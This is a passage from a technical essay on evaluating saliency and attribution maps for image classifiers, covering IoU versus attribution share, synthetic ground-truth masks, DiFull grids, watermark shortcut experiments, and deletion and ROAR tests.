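Squaring the scores also changes the share but not the ranking. In the invented map from Kim and colleagues, squaring raises the relevant object's share from 0.75 to 0.79. Arras and colleagues got the highest shares from options that squared the scores, so some of the difference between their shares and rank accuracies comes from this choice. Researchers who report shares should also report how they transformed the map.

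An advantage of shares is that they can be subtracted. On questions about a single object, Integrated Gradients placed 71% of its importance on that object and 97% on all objects in the scene. It therefore placed about 26% on the wrong objects and 3% on the background. The corresponding rank accuracies, 0.53 and 0.72, can't be subtracted because n is larger when the mask contains more objects.

None of the shares measures how much of the signal a map covers. A map that marks only one signal pixel has a share of 1, and Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, point out that such a map would be unhelpful despite its perfect score. They test methods on mosaics of four photographs, two from the class being explained and two from other classes. Their "precision" is the share of positive importance that falls on the two photographs from the explained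 class.

Fresz and colleagues add scores that use negative importance, assuming that a pixel from another class should count against the answer. Specificity, for example, is the negative importance on the wrong photographs divided by the total absolute importance there. B-cos networks had high precision but a specificity near zero, because they produced hardly any negative importance. They conclude that one score is not enough to choose a method. The additional scores don't measure coverage, since a pixel with zero importance contributes nothing to any of them.

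The mask also discards information, because it treats every signal pixel as equally important. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, replace it with graded values. They build images from parts, such as a bird's wings, and define a part's importance as the change in the model's output when they remove it. If the second object in Kim and colleagues' example mattered 0.8 times as much per pixel as the first, the invented map would be right and the mask wrong. But removing one part at a time can't detect redundancy, because if either of two parts is enough for the model to reach its answer, both get an importance of zero.

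### Which scores to report together

Signal IoU and attribution share together separate the four maps in the table. Both are high for the full map and low for the outline. A high share with a low IoU suggests a partial map, and a high IoU with a low share means that a lot of importance lies below the cut-off. Other questions need other pairs:

| Question | Scores |
|---|---|
| Does the map favour the signal over the distractor? | signal share and distractor share |
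| Do the highest-ranked pixels avoid the distractor? | signal IoU and the fraction of the distractor in the top-n set |
| Does the map mark only signal, even if it misses some? | signal share and top-n precision |
| Is misplaced importance close to the signal? | signal share and earth mover's distance |

The share is the safer main score when a network may use only part of the signal. IoU is more suitable when there is separate evidence that the network uses the whole signal.

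Anyone who reports IoU should also give enough detail for readers to interpret and reproduce it:

- n and how it was chosen, with results for at least one smaller and one larger value
- the sizes of the image, the signal and the distractor, and the highest distractor IoU these allow
- the treatment of colour channels, negative scores, blurring and ties
- the scores of a random map and of the image itself used as a map
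- the spread across images, and separate averages for each group of images or size of signal
- the signal and distractor shares of the same maps, before thresholding

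## Does a high score show that the explanation is correct?

Suppose that a saliency map has a signal IoU of 0.9. To conclude that the attribution method explains models correctly, we need three premises:

1. The mask marks the pixels that this model uses.
2. A map could not score so well without information from the model.
3. The result carries over to other models and other images.

### Does the mask mark what the model uses?

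As the baseball bat example showed, a mask is the wrong standard if the model relies on something else. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues therefore distinguish the ground truth of the data from the ground truth of the model. Someone who builds a synthetic image directly controls only the ground truth of the data, and *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) points out that a model isn't guaranteed to have learned the relationship built into the data. *Position* (2024) adds that some decisions have several equally valid explanations, in which case scoring against a single mask will give some good maps low scores.

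On real images, it is often unclear whether the model uses the marked region. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a network to identify the type of tumour in brain scans. It correctly classified 95% of pituitary tumours, but Grad-CAM placed only 3% of its importance inside the tumours that radiologists had outlined. Either the maps are poor or the network relies on other parts of the image. The second explanation is plausible because earlier work showed that a model can predict the tumour type in these scans from other cues, such as the surrounding anatomy.

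Han and Kim (2026), in *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, measured the overlap and the model's reliance separately. They studied two networks, a transformer and a convolutional network, that estimate, from ultrasound videos of the heart, what fraction of its blood the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. The overlap was the share of the highlighted region that fell inside a doctor's tracing of the ventricle. It was 3.55 times the chance level for the transformer and 4.20 times for the convolutional network.

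Han and Kim then replaced the ventricle with pixels sampled from elsewhere in the scan, and compared the effect with replacing another region of equal area. Replacing the ventricle changed the convolutional network's estimate 6 times as much as replacing the other region, but changed the transformer's estimate only twice as much. In 62% of the transformer's videos, neither the ventricle nor the highlighted region outside it passed the threshold for affecting the estimate. The overlap in those videos was still 3.39 times the chance level, so the maps highlighted the ventricle almost as strongly even when replacing it made little difference.

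The two networks also had different attribution methods, so the small gap in overlap can't be attributed to the networks alone. The replacement destroys the ventricle's structure but not its position, so a network that relied only on position would seem not to use the ventricle. Neither point explains why the overlap stayed so high in videos where the replacement had little effect.

One reply is that a benchmark's designers can check what the model uses, as Kim and colleagues did by measuring accuracy on each group of images. This is a good reply for whole objects, but the checks need careful design. When Han and Kim replaced the ventricle only in the two frames that doctors had traced, this affected the transformer no more than replacing another region did. From this test alone, they would have concluded that the transformer did not use the ventricle, when it could recover the information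 from the other 30 frames.

Behavioural checks also provide little evidence about which part of an object matters to the network. A network that recognised TextBox's larger box by a single edge would pass them all. So the checks can justify expecting a map to fall on the object, but a high IoU also requires the map to cover it.

### Fixing the answer in the structure of the network

A network's structure can give a stronger guarantee than its behaviour about which parts of an image affect its output. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) starts from a test that arranges four photographs of different classes in a 2 by 2 grid. The network recognises each photograph on its own with at least 99% confidence, so a map for one class should highlight that class's photograph. But the network processes the whole grid, so the other photographs can also affect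 the class's score. In one grid, two photographs showed different kinds of dog, and features of the second dog raised the score for the first. A map that highlights both dogs looks wrong, though it may correctly show what affected the network's score.

Their alternative, DiFull, passes each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and gives each its own classifier. The score for the top left photograph then depends only on that photograph, so any importance assigned outside it is an error under the influence standard. Blacking out the other photographs would not guarantee this, because a network can respond to the shape and position of a black patch.

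To make the test more revealing, Rao and colleagues put a second photograph of the same class in the bottom right corner. Grad-CAM highlighted both photographs. A simplified example shows why. Suppose one feature map detects wings and has a value of 1 throughout two photographs of butterflies and 0 elsewhere. The gradient of the top left score is 1 in the top left quarter of the grid and 0 in the rest. Grad-CAM multiplies the whole feature map by the average gradient, so both butterflies get 0.25. Half of the importance therefore lands on a photograph that has no connection to the score. Layer-CAM, a variant, multiplies each position by its own gradient, so the second butterfly gets zero.

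Gradient methods scored almost perfectly on DiFull because a disconnected pixel has a gradient of exactly zero. A method that gave a random score to every pixel with a non-zero gradient would also pass. On ordinary grids, the same gradient methods, applied to the input pixels, put positive importance outside the correct photograph nearly as often as inside it.

DiFull thus identifies pixels that a correct map must not highlight but, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge, it does not identify which pixels within the connected photograph the map should highlight. A mask of the connected photograph is therefore suitable for measuring attribution share but not IoU.

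### Could the score come from the image alone?

Even if the mask is right, a map might match it because the signal is easy to see. Comparing the map with random maps can't rule this out, since almost any method that responds to the image will beat them. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), a study of heatmaps for detecting AI-generated images, therefore recommends comparing a map with the best trivial control. On some XAI-TRIS tasks, that control would be an edge filter, which beat nearly all the attribution methods.

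*Feature salience* uses watermarks to investigate the problem. In a well-known 2019 demonstration, layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses. The watermark was more common on horses than on cars, so people took the map as evidence that the method had exposed a shortcut. But the method might have highlighted the watermark even if it had been equally common on both.

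The researchers trained networks to tell cats from dogs using three versions of the same photographs. In the first version, a pale, translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was informative about the label. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it was uninformative. The third had no watermarks. For each version, they trained 25 networks and made saliency maps of every test photograph with and without the watermark.

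Each map's score is its relative importance, the average importance of the watermark's pixels divided by the average for the whole photograph. A score of 1 means that the two averages are equal. The table gives the results for Integrated Gradients on photographs of cats. It also gives each network's AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen photograph of a dog gets a higher "dog" score than a randomly chosen photograph of a cat.

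| Watermark in training | Relative importance, watermark present | Relative importance, watermark absent | AUROC, no watermarks | AUROC, watermark on half of each class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| informative | 1.89 | 1.11 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| uninformative | 1.72 | 1.03 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| never present | 2.44 | 1.17 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

The AUROC shows that the networks in the top row had learned the shortcut, since they did much worse once the watermark stopped predicting the label. The maps barely show this, because adding the watermark raised its relative importance in every row, and most for networks trained without watermarks. An edge filter scored 1.79 on the same watermarked photographs, and the photograph itself, used as a map, scored 1.40.

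The other methods tested were deconvolution (DeConvNet above), a gradient-based version of SHAP, and two versions of relevance propagation. Depending on the method, the presence of the watermark in the test photograph explained 45% to 67% of the variation in relative importance. Whether the watermark had been informative or uninformative in training explained 2% to 3%. The difference was consistently in the expected direction but far too small to help someone looking at a single map. When the researchers included the networks trained without watermarks, the type of training explained 8% to 31%. Placing the watermark at random positions gave similar results.

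These percentages depend partly on the design. Adding a bright logo changes a photograph a lot, while the difference between the two kinds of watermark in training was moderate. Guessing from the watermark alone would be right 80% of the time in one case and 50% in the other. If the watermark had been a perfect shortcut, right every time, its effect on the maps might have been clearer.

A second experiment in the same paper used a stronger shortcut. The researchers trained networks to tell animals from vehicles in photographs, after darkening half of the animals and lightening half of the vehicles. When lightness no longer matched the label, the networks' AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64. This time the researchers measured how much importance each method gave to lightness, as opposed to hue and saturation. For four of the five methods, this importance depended mostly on whether the test photograph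 was light or dark, and much less on whether the network had learned the shortcut. The fifth, deconvolution, gave lightness extra importance in altered photographs only when the network had been trained on photographs where lightness predicted the class.

### Reversing the colours

The watermark had sharp edges and was brighter than what it covered. To find out which mattered more, the researchers reversed the brightness coding, so that 0 was the brightest value and 1 the darkest, and trained new networks. The photographs contained the same information as before, and the new networks were about as accurate as the original ones.

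For the gradient version of SHAP and one version of relevance propagation, adding the watermark now lowered the importance of the area it covered. Integrated Gradients showed the same reversal for networks trained with watermarks, and no visible change for the other networks. Deconvolution and the other version of relevance propagation still highlighted the watermark. The edge filter gives the same result under both codings, so edges can't explain the reversal.

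Some of the reversal follows from the formula for Integrated Gradients, which multiplies a pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline. With a baseline of zero, the formula multiplies the average gradient of a watermark pixel of brightness 0.9 by 0.9 under the usual coding and by 0.1 under the reversed one. Reversing the coding also changes the baseline from a black image to a white one. Someone who wants to know whether a network uses a watermark should not get a different answer because of how the file stores brightness, even though both maps could be defended as correct for their own baselines.

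### Could the networks be cancelling the watermark?

The strongest objection to the study is that an uninformative watermark can still influence a network's output. A network might measure the watermark where it covers the background and subtract it where it covers the animal. The watermark would then be a suppressor, and under the influence standard a correct map should highlight it. Adding watermarks hardly changed the accuracy of the networks trained on uninformative ones, but this doesn't rule out the objection, because we would expect the same result if those networks had learned to cancel the watermarks.

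The reply doesn't work for networks trained without watermarks, because they had no opportunity to learn to cancel them. The watermark may still deserve some of the importance it received in these networks, since adding watermarks lowered their AUROC from 0.90 to 0.87. However, adding watermarks lowered AUROC more, from 0.86 to 0.79, in the networks that had learned the shortcut, and Integrated Gradients gave the watermark less importance in those networks. AUROC is only a rough measure of influence, but on this evidence the maps rank the networks in the wrong order even by the influence standard.

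The study measures relative importance, and we can't work out the IoU from that. The watermark has 1,983 of the photograph's 16,384 pixels, or 12%, so a relative importance of 2 means the watermark gets 24% of the total importance. If both the watermark's share and the rest are spread evenly over their pixels, every watermark pixel outranks every other pixel, and the IoU is 1. If enough of the rest is concentrated on 1,983 pixels elsewhere, the IoU is 0.

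The result still undermines the second premise. A region can get extra importance because it is bright or has sharp edges, regardless of what the network has learned about it, and the signal in a synthetic image often has both properties. *Feature salience* does not completely dismiss other influences on importance, such as how informative a feature is. A high score may therefore come from how the signal looks or from how informative it is, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

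### Keeping the image fixed and changing the model

To separate these sources, we can keep the image fixed and change which region the model uses. Take images with two regions, A and B. Train one network on labels that depend only on A, and another on labels that depend only on B, and check that each has learned its own rule. Then make a map of the same image for each network, and calculate

contrast = IoU(T_A, A) − IoU(T_B, A)

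where T_A is the top-n set for the network that uses A, and T_B is the top-n set for the network that uses B. A method that looks only at the image produces the same map for both networks, so its contrast is zero. Here are some examples in which each region has 100 pixels and n is 100:

| Method | IoU with A, network uses A | IoU with A, network uses B | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights the region the network uses | 1 | 0 | 1 |
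| Puts 70 pixels on the region used and 30 on the other | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Puts 50 pixels on each region | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Always highlights A, because it is brighter | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An ordinary benchmark that tested only the network that uses A would give the method in the bottom row a perfect score.

Yang and Kim applied the same idea to average importance when they compared networks trained on objects with networks trained on scenes. They also tested whether maps follow smaller changes in what a network uses. They trained ten networks to classify scenes and varied how many of the ten kinds of scene contained a dog. When only bamboo forests had dogs, the dog was a useful clue, and removing it lowered the accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When every scene had a dog, removing it lowered accuracy only from 95% to 93%.

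A correct map should give the dog less importance as the dog becomes less useful. Grad-CAM's maps followed the change in accuracy closely. The other methods' maps changed much less, and Guided Backpropagation showed the edges of the dog every time.

We can run a version of this control in DiFull without retraining. We keep the grid with two butterflies but explain the bottom right score instead of the top left one. In the simplified example, Grad-CAM gives exactly the same map for both scores, although the scores depend on entirely different pixels.

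A high contrast shows that the map responds to what the network uses, but the map could still highlight the wrong part of the correct region. A low contrast is hard to interpret unless we know that each network ignores the other's region. The watermark study compared different networks on the same test photographs, but it is an incomplete version of the control because all the networks also used the animals, and some may have used the watermark for cancelling.

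### Do results carry over to other models and images?

Yang and Kim accept that a method that does well on their composed images may not do well on natural photographs. They argue that a bad result is more informative, because a method that fails an easy test is likely to fail a harder one.

This argument assumes that the harder test includes the difficulties of the easier one, which isn't always true. The plain gradient did badly on the black images of TextBox but was among the best methods in two of Yang and Kim's tests on photographs. We can generalize from a failure more safely when we know its cause. Grad-CAM's mistake on DiFull comes from averaging the gradient, which it does on every image, so it can confuse two objects of the same class whenever the score depends on only one of them.

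How well a saliency method scores can depend on a detail of the network. Rao and colleagues found that blurring the Input×Gradient maps of VGG11 made them much better at picking out the right photograph in a grid, but blurring brought no such improvement for ResNet18. They suspected batch normalization, which recentres the values passed between layers and so scrambles the signs of the contributions. When they tested a version of VGG11 with batch normalization, the benefit of blurring disappeared. Testing only the original VGG11 would have led to recommending blurring for networks in which it doesn't help.

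There is also evidence that some results carry over to other networks. In an extended study, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) found the same general trends in larger convolutional networks, including VGG19 and ResNet152. They added relevance propagation to the comparison, and it could outperform every other method, but only with rules chosen carefully for the network. A good score for relevance propagation is therefore evidence only about the rules and the kind of network tested.

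The score also depends on the images. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) report in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* that scores on one data set do not necessarily generalise to others, and recommend benchmarking methods separately for each use. *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* (2023) likewise advises caution with synthetic ground truth. The watermark study suggests that scores are likely to err upwards. If methods favour conspicuous structures, benchmarks with bright shapes or artificial lesions will overstate how well those methods find subtle cues, and a shortcut that nobody has noticed is more likely to be subtle.

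### Tests that need no mask

Testing the actual model on the actual photographs would avoid having to carry results over. Deletion tests can be run this way because they need no mask, but someone has to choose what replaces the deleted pixels.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* shows how much this choice matters. The researchers tested maps for a transformer that classifies breast scans, and measured the area under the confidence curve as they deleted patches. A lower area means a better map. They either painted the deleted patches black, using a value far below any in the scans, or made the transformer leave those patches out of its calculations:

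| Order of deletion | Painted black | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM (a variant of Grad-CAM) | 0.358 | 0.417 |

With black patches, Grad-CAM is barely better than a random order, and HiResCAM is slightly worse. When the transformer leaves the patches out, both are clearly better than random, even though the maps are the same. The black patches probably disrupted the network so much that it hardly mattered which were blacked out first. Leaving patches out is the better test, but it isn't possible with every kind of network.

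Tests of this kind can also disagree. Akter and colleagues retrained their tumour classifier so that its Grad-CAM maps would stay consistent when an image is flipped or cropped. The share of importance inside the tumour rose from 11% to 18%. The new maps scored better on a test that restores pixels in ranked order (0.78, up from 0.73, where higher is better) but worse on a deletion test (0.41, up from 0.36, where lower is better). On a third test, which removes whole regions, both scored 0.57. The differences were no larger than the variation between parts of the data. Akter and colleagues conclude that the better match with the tumours is not evidence that the new maps are more faithful.

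Retraining is meant to solve the problem of unfamiliar images. The ROAR (remove and retrain) test deletes the highest-ranked pixels from every image, trains a new network on what is left, and measures its accuracy. If the saliency map ranked the important pixels highest, the new network's accuracy should be low. Many popular methods do no better on this test than a random ranking. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* that the test itself often causes these poor results.

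A correct map can appear to fail under ROAR because ROAR measures the information left in the data, and the original network may not have used all of it. Suppose that two watermarks each reveal the label and the network uses only the one on the left. A correct map ranks that watermark first. After ROAR deletes it, a new network trained on the altered images learns to use the one on the right and stays accurate, so the map appears to have failed.

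A second reason, which Cai and colleagues emphasise, is that ROAR deletes pixels from the highest score down, so pixels with negative scores remain, and these are often part of the object. For example, fur might add 1 to a network's raw score for "cat" and 2 to its raw score for "dog". If the two scores were equal before, the fur lowers the probability of "cat" from 0.50 to 0.27, even though it raises the raw score for "cat". The fur remains after the deletion, and the new network can learn to recognise cats from it.

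An alternative to ROAR is to keep the highest-ranked pixels and delete the rest. This version adjusts only the final layer of the original network instead of training a new one, which makes the test about 100 times faster and keeps the tested network closer to the one being explained. In a comparison of three methods on small data sets, ROAR ranked all three below random with 90% of the pixels deleted. When the top pixels were kept instead, Integrated Gradients was consistently the best of the three.

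Cai and colleagues count this result in favour of their test, because theory led them to expect Integrated Gradients to win. If that is a reason to trust the test, the test can't also be independent evidence for Integrated Gradients. But the test doesn't always favour Integrated Gradients. On ImageNet photographs, they compared accuracy after keeping the top pixels with accuracy after deleting them, and used the area between the two curves as a score. Integrated Gradients scored 21.5 for ResNet50, a convolutional network, but only 3.3 for a Swin transformer, where its pixel ranking was almost indistinguishable from a random one.

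One possible cause is that contributions cancel along the path from the baseline. For the function (x₁ − x₂)², with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), the gradient is zero everywhere on the straight line between them. Integrated Gradients therefore assigns zero to both x₁ and x₂, although changing either one alone would change the output. Adding noise to the points on the path breaks the cancellation, and a version of Integrated Gradients that does this scored about 30 on both networks.

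Keeping the top pixels has its own weakness, because the pattern of kept pixels can reveal the label. An edge filter would keep the object's outline, and the adjusted layer might learn to classify the object from that. The filter could then do well on this test too, even though it uses no information about the network.
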